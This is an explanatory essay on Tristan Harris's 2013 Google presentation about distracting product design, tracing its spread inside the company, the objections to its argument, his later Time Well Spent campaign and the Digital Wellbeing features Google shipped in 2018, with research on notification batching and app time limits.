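# Tristan Harris's 2013 presentation on attention at Google, and what it shows about ethics efforts inside companies

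## How the presentation spread inside Google, and what followed

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, sent about ten colleagues a slide presentation titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", in which he asked the company to stop designing products that distract people. The presentation reached thousands of employees, and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, learned of it. Harris spent most of the next three years at the company as a "design ethicist", studying how products should influence people. By most accounts few products changed. He then left to campaign from outside, and in 2018 Google announced phone features that resembled some of his proposals. The episode bears on how much employees at any company can achieve when the change they want conflicts with how the company earns money.

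Most people pay Google nothing for search, Gmail or YouTube. Advertisers pay instead, to show ads to particular kinds of people. Luigi Zingales and Kate Waldock, who interviewed Harris in May 2018 on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, described this as a two-sided market, in which a company gives users a free product so that it can charge advertisers for access to them. The longer people look at their screens, the more ads they see and the more data companies collect about them, as CBS News noted in *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), a 60 Minutes report on Harris and others. Markets like this, where companies earn money by holding people's attention, are called the attention economy.

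Google's products do not all depend on attention to the same degree. Harris said on *Capitalisn't* that YouTube was stuck in a model of maximising watch time. But he told Bianca Bosker, for her November 2016 Atlantic profile *The Binge Breaker*, that increasing the time people spent on Gmail was never an explicit goal while he worked there. So a request to distract people less threatened revenue more directly in some parts of the company than in others.

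The deck is a case of insider ethics, in which an employee tries to change what a company does on moral grounds while still working there. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who object to what an organisation does can argue for change within it, which he called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". Harris tried voice for nearly three years before he left Google.

### Stanford, Apture and the Gmail team

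As a student at Stanford, Harris worked in the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B. J. Fogg taught engineers how software can change behaviour. Fogg's model is simple. A person does something when they want to do it, are able to do it, and get a prompt at the right moment, as Ian Leslie explained in a 2016 article for 1843 magazine, *The Scientists Who Make Apps Addictive*. A phone that buzzes is a prompt in exactly this sense. Only one of the ten sessions in Fogg's course dealt with the ethics of these techniques, which troubled Harris, according to Bosker. (Fogg told her that ethics ran through the whole curriculum.)

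Harris dropped out of his master's programme to found Apture, a start-up whose software let readers of a news site look up a term without leaving the page. He described the experience in a November 2017 talk at Stanford, *Making Technology Less Manipulative*. He had recruited a team of twelve on the promise of helping people learn, but he sold the product to publishers such as The Economist on the promise that readers would spend more time on their sites, and the business depended on the second promise. He found the gap between the two hard to admit, with investors' money spent and his employees' livelihoods at stake. Google bought Apture in 2011, largely to hire its staff. By the time Harris arrived at Google, he had already worked under the incentive he would later criticise.

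Harris joined the Gmail team, where designers discussed whether a phone should buzz for every new email. He told PBS News Hour in January 2017 that the team treated this as a design question, even though the buzzing would interrupt a billion people at dinner with their families. He added that nobody ever set out to addict people to email. In a November 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO podcast, he recalled an engineer proposing the buzz in passing. Other conversations were about whether a message should bounce when the user scrolls, or expand vertically instead of sliding sideways. Harris wanted the team to ask when email makes someone's life better. This account of the meetings comes only from Harris, though he did include the line about the buzzing phone in the deck at the time, as an example of thinking that was not rigorous enough.

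### From ten recipients to thousands

After about a year at Google, Harris was burnt out and had more or less decided to leave. He said in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) that he worked on the slides at home for a couple of hours every night. Bosker writes that Harris released them six months after he attended Burning Man, a festival held around the start of September. This fits the date of February 2013 given by Casey Newton in *Google's new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation* (The Verge, May 2018).

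The fullest account of the next day comes from the 2017 Stanford talk. Harris sent the deck to about ten people and half expected Google to fire him for it. The next morning he had some emails in reply. He clicked through to the comments and saw that 150 people had the file open, since Google Slides shows how many people are viewing a document at that moment. Later that day the number was 450. He also learned that people had told Page about the deck in three separate meetings that day. In the film, he said he got messages from every department, some from employees who saw the problem in their own children.

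This account all comes from Harris, and his numbers have changed over the years. He put the number of initial recipients at ten in 2017 and 2018, 15 to 20 in the film, and about 50 in the 2025 podcast and an April 2026 interview with Chris Williamson. His figure for the peak audience has stayed between 400 and 500. Ten is the better figure for the recipients because it is the earliest and both Bosker and Newton printed it, though they may well have got it from Harris too. Even an increase from 50 readers to 500 in a day would mean the presentation spread far beyond the people he sent it to, but the changing numbers are a reason to treat the exact counts as recollection.

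Leslie gives a different account of the beginning, in which Harris had already resigned and the slides came from a farewell talk to Google's staff that unexpectedly went viral. Leslie may have compressed the events, since Harris was planning to leave. But in the other accounts Harris sent a file to a few colleagues, and on *Capitalisn't* he said he was asking them for feedback. Near the start of the surviving text, he also says he wants "to create a movement at Google", which would be an odd aim for someone who had already resigned.

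The number of simultaneous viewers doesn't show how many people saw the deck in total, and the two main press accounts give very different totals. Bosker wrote in 2016 that it spread to more than 5,000 employees, including Page. Newton, who interviewed former employees, wrote in 2018 that tens of thousands eventually viewed it. Neither explains where the figure came from, and Google declined to comment to either. Both figures could be right if 5,000 was an earlier total and the deck kept circulating, as Newton's interviews suggest it did, but "more than 5,000" is the safer claim.

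The psychologist Paul Marsden put a transcript of the deck online under the title *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. On the last slides, Harris invites readers to join a group called "Attention-respectful Googlers", which already had more than 1,500 members. Joining a group takes a little more commitment than opening a file, so this is better evidence of sympathy than any count of viewers. The surviving text is probably a later version than the one Harris first sent, since a group that size is unlikely to have existed before the deck circulated. Revision might also explain why Bosker and CBS News give 144 slides, while Newton, who published a copy, gives 141.

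Other people confirm that the deck started a discussion. Mamie Rheingold, then on Google's staff, organised a question-and-answer session with Harris at headquarters and told Bosker that he had succeeded in opening a conversation about the subject. Former employees told Newton that the slides drew both supporters and sceptics, and that colleagues often cited the deck in internal disputes over features designed to maximise attention. This is the most concrete sign of influence in any of the accounts, and it does not depend on Harris's memory. But Newton names none of the features, so it is unclear whether the people citing the deck ever won those disputes.

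Page's interest is harder to gauge. Bosker reports that Page discussed the deck with Harris in a meeting a year later, a long gap for something that supposedly came up in three of Page's meetings in one day. On *Capitalisn't*, Harris mentioned a meeting with Page but described no decision that came out of it.

### A design ethicist without authority over products

The deck changed Harris's own job. In the Stanford talk, he said an executive who had seen it offered him "a little corner in his lab in New York" where he could study ethical design. He did not name the executive, and he said he gave himself the title of design ethicist. Leslie writes that Google persuaded Harris to stay and created a new title for him, "design ethicist and product philosopher". Bosker gives the title only as "product philosopher".

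This difference matters more than the number of slides. If Google created the post, then someone in management presumably wanted an ethicist. If Harris chose the title himself, for a position that one sympathetic executive had found for him, the company had committed itself to very little. Harris's version is first-hand and makes the job sound less important, which makes it somewhat more credible, but it rests only on his word.

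He divided the work into three problems, trying first to map all the ways a design can manipulate a human mind, then to work out what would make persuasion ethical, and finally to decide which values could justify steering people at all. He admitted in the Stanford talk that he did not know what he was doing. He stayed at Google because he thought that it, unlike most companies, could defend people against the rest of the industry, since Android and Chrome stand between users and all the other products that compete for their attention. Bosker describes the practical side of the role as research into ways Google could adopt ethical design.

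None of this gave Harris authority over products. He describes studying and persuading, and never mentions being able to block a launch or assign engineers to a feature. Kent Bye, who interviewed him in July 2019 for *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*, said in his introduction that Harris had not had much power or leverage at Google, though Harris does not use those words himself. Product teams could adopt his ideas if they liked them, but presumably did not have to.

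Harris's colleagues mostly carried on as before. Chris Messina, a designer at Google at the time, remembered the reaction to the slides as "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work." Harris told Bosker that he ran into "inertia" because teams had product road maps to follow and put fixing obviously broken tools ahead of rethinking services that worked. Some colleagues mistakenly thought he wanted to ban people from social media, or that sending fewer notifications would be enough.

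Harris himself is blunter. He told CBS News that the deck led to no changes, and in *The Social Dilemma* he follows the story of its spread with "And then… nothing." Taken literally, that is too strong, since the deck produced a discussion, a group of at least 1,500 people and a job. Newton's wording, that "little direct action" resulted, fits the witnesses' accounts better. The evidence that little changed is stronger than the evidence for the viewer counts, because Messina says much the same as Harris and had less stake in the story. Google declined to comment, so neither Bosker nor Newton could report how the managers who kept to their road maps saw the matter, or whether any of them later made a decision with the deck in mind.

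The accounts also disagree about when Harris left. Bosker says December 2015, Newton says 2016, and Leslie, writing in 2016, says "earlier this year". A departure around the turn of the year would explain all three, and the exact date makes little difference to how long he tried. From February 2013 to December 2015 is two years and ten months, which Harris rounds to three years and Rachel Lerman of the Associated Press describes as more than two. Lerman reports him saying that he could not get traction inside the company. Leslie writes that Harris had come to believe that his colleagues, though polite, would not take him seriously until pressure came from outside.

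## The deck's argument and the objections to it

Harris spread his argument over more than 140 slides, most with only a few words on them, and never set it out formally. As a list of premises, it looks like this:

1. A handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook shape how millions of people spend their attention.
2. Human minds have predictable weaknesses.
3. Products can exploit those weaknesses, so what people do with their phones is not always a free choice.
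4. Successful products compete by exploiting them, so a company that stops will lose out to companies that carry on.
5. Only large institutions can reset the standard for everyone, and Google is well placed to do so because it has "fortunate incentives": its main business is answering searches and letting people get on with their lives.

Harris concluded that Google should adopt a design ethic of minimising distraction and set up a team to maintain it, as it had done to standardise the look of its products. According to Newton, one slide was a mock-up of a Verge page announcing the new team.

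These designers' influence is hard to dispute. Harris pointed out that Google set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones, and that millions of office workers spent a third of their day in its email product. One of his figures looks wrong, though. He wrote that Google shapes more than 11 billion interruptions a day, but the only count he gave was 4 trillion notifications a year on iOS, Apple's system. That is about 11 billion a day, so he seems to have credited Google with Apple's notifications. Google's own number could easily have been as large, given its share of phones.

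### Five weaknesses

People are bad at forecasting how long things will take. Harris's example was a Facebook notification that a friend has tagged you in a photo. Clicking the button shows you the photo, but you are often really choosing whether to stop what you are doing and spend 20 minutes on Facebook. Clicking on a related video can lead to staying up until 3am and regretting it. Harris wanted products to help users foresee these consequences.

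He gave the share button as another case of bad forecasting. Sharing an article, he wrote, means making about 26 friends spend 10 minutes each reading it. That adds up to 260 minutes, or more than four hours, for one click. This is an upper limit, since many friends will ignore the article and some will be glad they read it. Sharing also differs from the photo and the video because it uses other people's time, so a better forecast helps only if the people sharing care about their friends' time.

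The deck's best-known comparison is to slot machines, which deliver intermittent variable rewards, meaning rewards that arrive at unpredictable times. Harris asked whether people pull down to refresh their email because they want new email or to see what they'll get. He called inboxes and infinite feeds "attention casinos" and proposed that designers minimize such rewards.

Harris attributed the fear of missing out to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Most messages are trivial (his example was a kitten on rollerblades), but one could be about a nuclear bomb, so people check all of them. He proposed giving users confidence that they could disconnect without missing anything important.

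People also decide differently when they react immediately than when they stop to consider, a contrast psychologists describe as fast and slow thinking. If scrolling takes no effort, people move to the next item before they have thought about it. Harris wanted designers to leave enough friction for people to pause. He noted that Google already did this with food by keeping unhealthy snacks in jars and slightly out of sight. Bosker mentions a Google experiment in which employees ate fewer M&M's after the company moved them from clear containers to opaque ones.

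Finally, Harris argued that technology stresses people, which makes them more likely to give in to an urge. His example was "email apnea", the claim that people stop breathing when they read their email. He asked for designs that create calmer states of mind.

His general proposals for Google were less specific than this list might suggest. He proposed that products interrupt people less often, hold back unimportant alerts, put temptations further away from someone trying to get something done, and deliver notifications in digests by default. Batching would address several of the weaknesses, because alerts that come at set times are predictable, and people who trust that urgent messages will still get through have less reason to check. But someone has to decide which messages are urgent, and Harris offered no rule for that.

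### How well the psychology holds up

The slot machine comparison has respectable support. Psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards keep a behaviour going. Clark and Zack (2022), in *Engineered highs*, argue that unpredictable winnings in gambling may affect the brain's dopamine signalling in a way that allows learning similar to that in drug addiction. The University of Michigan's *Social media copies gambling methods* quotes Mark Griffiths, who studies behavioural addiction at Nottingham Trent University, as calling variable rewards the key to why social media users repeatedly check their screens.

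But a casino sets the odds on its machines, and it's not clear that technology companies do anything equivalent. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 paper on status and polarisation, finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms follow a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. According to the paper, the evidence supports the weaker claim that feedback on social platforms is variable and intermittent in a way that can keep people engaged. Harris's example of email fits this claim, because Google doesn't decide when your friends write to you, though it does decide whether each message makes your phone buzz.

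How often people check their phones may also matter, separately from total screen time. In *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control* (2026), young people checked their phones about 64 times during the school day on average. Those who checked more often did worse on a test of cognitive control, while screen time was not detectably linked to scores. This fits Harris's focus on interruptions, but the sample was small and the result is a correlation. Young people with weaker self-control may check their phones more.

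The best recent experiments suggest that, for most people, none of this amounts to addiction. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for three patterns known from drug addiction: a heightened drive to get the reward, a drive that exceeds enjoyment, and persistence after the reward gets worse. In the first experiment, 95 young adults repeatedly chose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. They were no more driven to earn TikTok than Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, but only because people liked it less, whereas in drug addiction the gap grows because wanting increases.

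The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. For part of the session, the reward was time on a greyscale, silent version of the app. The self-described addicts did not persist with this worse version more than the others did, and scores on a standard addiction questionnaire were unrelated to any of the three patterns.

These results are less damaging to Harris than they first appear. Netflix plays the next episode automatically, so the first experiment compared two products that he might criticise. In the second, participants as a whole were about as willing to work for the grey, silent TikTok as for the normal one, although they enjoyed it much less. That could mean the measure was not sensitive enough, but a habit would produce the same result. Gunschera and colleagues did not test how people react to cues, such as a buzzing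 phone, the mechanism the deck relies on most. They also emphasise that the distress people report is real, whatever its cause.

"Habit" may well be a better word than "addiction". Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, while only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Estimates vary widely with the sample and the cut-off. In *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* (2026), 18.3% of 720 students in Madhya Pradesh scored above the threshold on the same kind of questionnaire that Gunschera and colleagues found unrelated to their measures.

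Harris used the word "addictive" in the deck, but his argument doesn't depend on products being addictive. He claimed that they lead people to act against their better judgment, which a bad habit can also do.

The evidence for email apnea is much weaker. Linda Stone, a former Microsoft executive, noticed in 2007 that she held her breath or breathed shallowly while answering email. She was doing daily breathing exercises for a respiratory problem at the time, which presumably made her more alert to it. According to *Are You Breathing?* (Stone, 2014), she then tested friends at her dining table with a device that tracked pulse and heart rate variability, and concluded that about 80% of the people she observed had the condition. She called this "kitchen table science" in an interview for NPR's *Body Electric*, quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Screen apnea* (2024). The description is fair, because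 her device measured breathing only indirectly and she chose the participants from people she knew.

Stone acknowledges that very few studies have looked at the subject. She cites one that found signs of stress in students who were texting and another that measured heart rate variability during email use, but evidence that email can be stressful doesn't show that most people stop breathing. On a slide his argument hardly needed, Harris turned her observation into a flat statement about everyone. He added that the liver dumps glucose and cholesterol into the blood, which is part of Stone's description of the fight-or-flight response in general.

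### Eyal's objection

The best-known critic of Harris's position is Nir Eyal, who wrote *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products. He has lectured or consulted for companies including LinkedIn and Instagram. Eyal told Bosker that asking designers to give up these techniques amounts to saying "Don't make your products fun to use." In his view, social media satisfies an appetite for entertainment, as television and novels do. He also argues that older generations always think a new technology is ruining the young, and that people always adapt.

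In an interview with Sean Blanda (2019), *Nir Eyal wants you to stop blaming technology*, Eyal explained how he expects this to happen. His childhood home had ashtrays everywhere because guests expected to smoke, although neither of his parents did by then. No law has ever banned smoking in someone's living room, but today he would throw out a guest who tried it. He thinks social norms will limit phone use in the same way.

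I would be a mistake to dismiss this, since manners around phones do change.

But smoking is an awkward example for Eyal. Norms shifted over decades, after many people had died, and governments helped by restricting advertising and banning smoking in public places. Cigarettes also stayed much the same while people adapted to them, whereas companies keep revising their apps to hold attention. Harris made this point to Bosker, saying that a thousand people on the other side of the screen are working to break down his self-control.

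Eyal himself wants designers to distinguish enjoyable products from exploitative ones with a "regret test", in which they ask whether people would still do what the designer intends if they knew everything the designer knows. YouTube would fail the test in Harris's example of the late-night viewer. The test is similar to the deck's proposal that products should help people forecast consequences, so the two men disagree more about how many people need help and who should provide it than about good design.

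Eyal estimates that a single-digit percentage of users are addicted. In his essay *"Addicted" to Technology?*, he argues that companies should contact people who use their products excessively and offer help, and that regulating everyone else's use makes no sense. This policy would be sensible if addiction were the whole problem, but it does little for the much larger group who are not addicted and still regularly lose an evening they had meant to spend differently. Most of Harris's examples involve these people.

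Eyal also warns that people who believe technology has hijacked their brains will stop trying to control their use. Anderson and Wood found some support for this. When they prompted Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction, the users felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "addiction", but Google could batch notifications without telling anyone they were addicted.

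### Who decides what is a distraction?

A related objection is that adults can decide for themselves how to spend their time, and that it is paternalistic for Google to decide for them. Eyal told Blanda that he doesn't want a notification every time he has been on Twitter for too long. The deck is especially open to this objection because Harris began by complaining that a few designers, mostly white men aged 25 to 35 in San Francisco, had too much influence over everyone's attention. His solution would leave the same people in charge and ask them to use their influence better. He compared them to doctors, but patients can usually ask a doctor for a different treatment, and doctors answer to a profession outside the company that employs them.

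The best reply is that Google has to choose a default. A new phone either buzzes for every email or it doesn't, and many people will never change the setting. A quieter default takes nothing away from people who want the buzz, since they can switch it back on. Many people who dislike distraction can't just put the phone away, because they need it for work. Some of the harm from distraction also falls on other people, like the 26 friends, so even someone who thinks society should interfere only to prevent harm to others has a reason to care about it.

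This reply works better for some of the proposals than for others. Batching that users can turn off is easy to defend, but deliberately slowing a product down is harder to justify because it also affects people who have already thought about what they want. Harris wanted to serve users' better judgment, but the deck contains no method for finding out what that judgment is.

### Why would Google accept the cost?

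The hardest problem for the argument is that one of its own premises counts against it. Harris wrote that successful products can't stop exploiting people's weaknesses without sacrificing their growth. He called the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does what is best for itself and together they use up something everyone needs. If that applies to Google too, an appeal to its conscience should fail. Harris's response was that Google is different because search makes money by getting people what they want quickly.

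This is plausible for search. An advertiser pays to reach someone who is looking for something, and a person who finds it quickly has a reason to come back. Google similarly says in its statement *Our commitment* that its aim "since day one" has been to help people find things quickly. A company's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but here it matches how the product earns money.

A better argument than the one about search is that Google controls Android, so it could change how notifications work for every app on the phone at once. No app would then be at a disadvantage to its rivals for interrupting people less, and much of the lost attention would have gone to other companies' apps. Harris came close to making this argument when he wrote that Google sets the standards for half the world's phones. Users or developers might still prefer Apple's phones, but that risk is smaller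 than the one an individual app would face if it cut its interruptions alone.

In 2013, however, Google's executives were more concerned with Facebook than with search. Messina told Newton that the threat consumed them, and the company was two years into building Google+, a social network meant to compete with Facebook. Messina said Harris "simply wasn't providing any arrows" for that fight. For a product like Google+, restraint looked like a way to lose, as Harris's own claim about competition would predict.

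YouTube is the clearest exception to the "fortunate incentives", and Harris himself described it in the deck as the site that keeps people up until 3am. More viewing means more advertising, so YouTube's incentives are the opposite of search's. He acknowledged to Bosker that divisions such as YouTube benefit from coaxing people to stare at their screens.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, negligent in the design of their platforms. It awarded $3 million in damages to a woman who had started using YouTube at the age of six, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, endless feeds and notifications. In response, YouTube described itself as a video platform like television, and said she had watched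 its short-form videos for only about a minute a day on average. The judge denied motions for a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict concerns harm to one child and does not settle the scientific question about addiction. But the comparison with television, whatever its legal merits, does not support Harris's premise, since commercial television also earns more when people watch longer.

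Harris later gave up the premise. In Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), he grouped Google with Facebook as companies whose real aim is to capture people's attention, whatever their stated missions. In written answers to Senator John Thune, he described the harms as "intrinsic to their business model". This view fits better with what he had written about competition, but it removes the reason he had given for expecting Google to act on its own.

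Google might still accept the cost of restraint if a backlash would be worse. When the company announced its Digital Wellbeing features in 2018, a developer at the event told Quartz that the move "may stop a long-term backlash" (*Google wants you to use its products less*). The deck appealed to consumers' trust in Google, but in 2013 Harris could not point to many users who were threatening to withdraw it.

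## Time Well Spent, the Center for Humane Technology and the phone features of 2018

After he left Google, Harris campaigned under the name Time Well Spent. According to Bosker, in late 2016 he was the campaign's only employee and paid for it himself, with volunteers offering to help. Joe Edelman, who co-directed a think tank promoting more respectful software, did much of the research behind the campaign and led workshops with Harris. James Williams, another former Google employee, co-founded the movement, as Maria Farrell notes in *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, 2020). He later published a book about attention.

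Harris and Edelman were drafting a code of conduct for designers, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, to discourage them from exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. Harris also wanted a certificate for software, like the organic label on food. He already had a few apps in mind for it, including Pocket, which saves articles to read later. To find others, he experimented with software that would record how many hours a person spent in each app each week and then ask which apps had been worthwhile. The answers could go into a public ranking meant to shame apps that people used heavily and regretted.

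This gave Harris a way to find out what users wanted on reflection, which the deck had lacked. He suggested that people might pay $7 a month for a version of Facebook designed to serve them. He admitted to Bosker that this would create a new inequality, but hoped the better software would eventually reach everyone.

In February 2018 Time Well Spent became the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit. Harris co-founded it with Aza Raskin, a designer who had worked at Mozilla, and Randima Fernando, who had run the education nonprofit Mindful Schools. Common Dreams (2018) describes a larger launch group of four former Facebook employees and investors, two former Google employees and a technologist. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, was one of the leaders.

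The Center had more ways to apply pressure than Harris did at Google. It joined the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in a campaign called Truth About Tech. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018) describes the campaign as a mix of public education, ethical design standards and lobbying for regulation. Nellie Bowles reported plans to advertise at 55,000 public schools in *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built* (2018). The Center also backed a bill to fund research into technology's effects on children's health, according to Quartz. Since 2023 it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence, where Harris sees a similar race between companies.

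### Facebook and "time well spent"

Facebook used the slogan before the Center launched. In a post on 11 January 2018, which eWeek reprinted in part, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that bringing people closer together could "help make sure that Facebook is time well spent". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Harris had spoken at an internal meeting of Facebook's designers by late 2016, so some people at the company knew his campaign.

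The main change was to the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first. Adam Mosseri, who ran it, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would prioritize posts likely to start conversations between people. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. The reduction applied to non-advertising content, according to a Reuters report, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018).

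At the end of the month, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had already cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. It made these cuts in the last quarter of 2017, before the change to the News Feed. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users, so the cuts came to roughly two minutes each. Advertising revenue in the same quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier. A small cut therefore did not stop Facebook from growing, but two minutes is too little to test Harris's claim that companies lose growth when they show restraint.

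In the autumn of 2018, after the News Feed change, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. His example was a BuzzFeed post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from users criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook's own researchers concluded that the change was making the News Feed "an angrier place", according to Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the same investigation. They also found that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to provoke outrage.

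Nieman Lab had reported similar patterns about 14 months after the change, but cautioned that divisive material might have risen regardless of the algorithm. The internal research is stronger evidence because it describes publishers responding to the new incentive. Harris used "time well spent" to mean time that people would judge worthwhile afterwards, whereas Facebook promoted posts that got people to interact, which arguments do very well.

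### What Google shipped

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Digital Wellbeing on 8 May 2018 at the company's annual developer conference. He talked about the fear of missing out, one of the five weaknesses in Harris's deck, and offered "JOMO", the joy of missing out, as the alternative.

The features were modest. Google's *Technology for today's world* describes a dashboard showing how long people use their phones, how often they unlock them and how many notifications they receive. Users could set a daily limit for an app, or use Wind Down, which reminds them to stop scrolling at bedtime. YouTube added a record of time watched and an optional reminder to take a break.

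| Proposal in the deck | What Google shipped | When | Default or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch notifications into digests by default | A daily digest of YouTube notifications | 2018 | Optional |
| Interrupt people less | "Flip to Shhh", which silences a phone when the user turns it face down | 2018 | Optional |
| | YouTube notifications without sound from 10pm to 8am | By September 2020 | Default; users can change it |
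| Add friction | App timers, and a grey screen at bedtime | 2018, at first in beta on Google's Pixel phones | Optional |
| | Pause Point, a ten-second wait before opening a distracting app | 2026, only on the Pixel 11 as of August | Optional |
| Create a team to standardise design ethics | A cross-company wellbeing team with four design principles | Team at work from about 2018; principles in 2020 | Advice to designers |

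The gap is widest for batching. Newton listed a notification digest among the features of the new Android, but Google described it as a feature of YouTube alone, which users had to turn on. Someone who never opened the settings would still have received notifications one at a time.

The wellbeing team is the closest Google came to the design-ethics team that Harris had proposed. Google's *People-First Principles for Digital Wellbeing* (2020) calls for using defaults to support wellbeing, making people aware of their habits, providing clear settings, and adapting to a person's circumstances. The team also prepared guidelines and a workshop kit. Maggie Stanphill, who led its user-experience work, told Google's blog in 2020 that she had an "advocate role" and that the team provided expertise to the rest of the company. She did not mention any power to stop a launch. Harris had no such power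 in his job, and unlike Stanphill, he did not have a chief executive's public commitment behind him.

The team's experience also brought its approach closer to the one in Harris's presentation. Google had begun by showing people their total screen time. When people went online during the pandemic to see their friends and families, these reminders left them "ashamed, confused, and generally annoyed", as the designer Sara Lunder explained in Google's *Designing for Digital Wellbeing*. Google couldn't measure which use was unintentional, so Lunder and her colleagues turned, as Harris had, to better defaults, which help people without asking them to manage anything.

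Progress since then has been slow. 9to5Google's *Google has ignored Android's Digital Wellbeing tools for years, so what's next?* (2026) says that the dashboard has barely changed and that anyone can get past an app timer in a couple of taps. Pause Point is a more serious attempt to slow people down. According to Google's *Reclaim your time with Pause Point*, it asks people why they are opening the app during the ten-second pause, and they have to restart the phone to switch it off. But Android Authority's *Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms* (2026) reports that it is limited to a phone costing nearly $1,000, and users have to opt in.

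### How much credit does the deck deserve?

Probably a little, and Harris's later campaign deserves rather more.

There is some evidence that the deck influenced Google. Former employees remembered colleagues citing it in disputes over features, and some of the features Google shipped resemble Harris's proposals. The Center told its members, in *An Important Turning Point for the Tech Industry*, that "our collective public pressure has made a direct difference", and pointed out that Google's announcement included suggestions from the deck. But public pressure could have moved Google even if everyone there had forgotten the deck. The resemblance is also weak evidence, because silencing a phone and bundling its alerts are fairly obvious ideas. Newton notes that Harris was not the only employee arguing for restraint.

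The dashboard, the most prominent feature of 2018, was not proposed in the deck and looks much more like the ideas Harris presented after he left Google. By 2016 he was telling audiences that technology should let people see where their time goes, and Bosker describes him imagining a phone that alerts its owner after the 14th unlock in an hour. He was also showing an inbox that would remind people when they had used up the time they meant to spend on email. The campaign is therefore a more plausible influence than the slides, although other designers could have reached the same ideas independently.

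The timing also supports this. Google wrote in 2018 that its teams had turned to these features "over the past year", so the work seems to have begun around 2017, four years after the deck and more than a year after Harris left. By then he was criticising the industry on national television. Google's circumstances had also changed, since it was winding down Google+ by 2018.

Google credited user research for the features. TechRadar's *Google diagnoses our smartphone addiction, prescribes chill pill* reports that the company's researchers had found that phones loaded with social media, email and news apps created "a constant sense of obligation". A company spokeswoman gave the same explanation in CBS News' *Inside Silicon Valley's surprising push to help people unplug*. The research may well have shaped the features, but it doesn't explain why Google studied the problem when it did, since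 it could have run a similar study in 2013.

Quartz interpreted Google's new phone features as an attempt to avoid the kind of trouble Facebook was then in over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. That scandal broke only two months before Google announced the features, so it could not have prompted the year of work behind them, but it may have encouraged Google to present them so prominently at its conference.

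Rivalry with Apple is harder to assess. Apple announced similar tools in June 2018, a month after Google, so Google was not copying a finished product. But Google may have wanted to be first, since Apple had already put up a website about phone controls for families in March. Apple's tools are also a reason not to give the deck much credit, because the slides had circulated among Google's employees, yet both companies announced much the same features within weeks of each other. Public criticism of both companies is a better explanation, and Harris was responsible for a good part of it.

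### Do the tools work?

Batching has the most direct support. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people in India to receive their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. After two weeks, those who got three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. Hourly batches did much less. People who received no notifications got few of the benefits and became more anxious about missing something, which fits the deck's account of loss aversion.

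The outcomes were self-reported and two weeks is short, but this is good evidence for something close to what Harris proposed. It is weaker evidence for what Google shipped, because a YouTube digest doesn't affect the other apps on the phone.

The best evidence on time limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They used an app to track the phone use of about 2,000 American Android users. Some participants, chosen at random, could set daily limits on their own apps. Having this option reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although nobody paid them to cut down. The researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use.

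Many people evidently want help with self-control and will use it when they have it. But the limits in the experiment were often stricter than Android's. Some participants had to wait before they could override a limit, and others couldn't override it at all. A timer that people can dismiss in two taps might achieve much less.

Some evidence also supports friction. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) summarises a field study of one sec, an app that imposes a short breathing pause before another app opens. Its users spent less time on Instagram and felt more in control, without much frustration. Pause Point works in nearly the same way. However, the study compared people with themselves, and people who sign up for help may cut down anyway. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* (2026) describes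 a 20-day app programme after which phone use fell by similar amounts in the programme and control groups.

People don't have to give up their phones to benefit. In a German trial described in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024), participants spent a week using their phones as usual, for an hour less a day, or not at all. Both cutting down and abstaining improved life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down. But the trial relied on participants' reports of their own phone use, which are often inaccurate.

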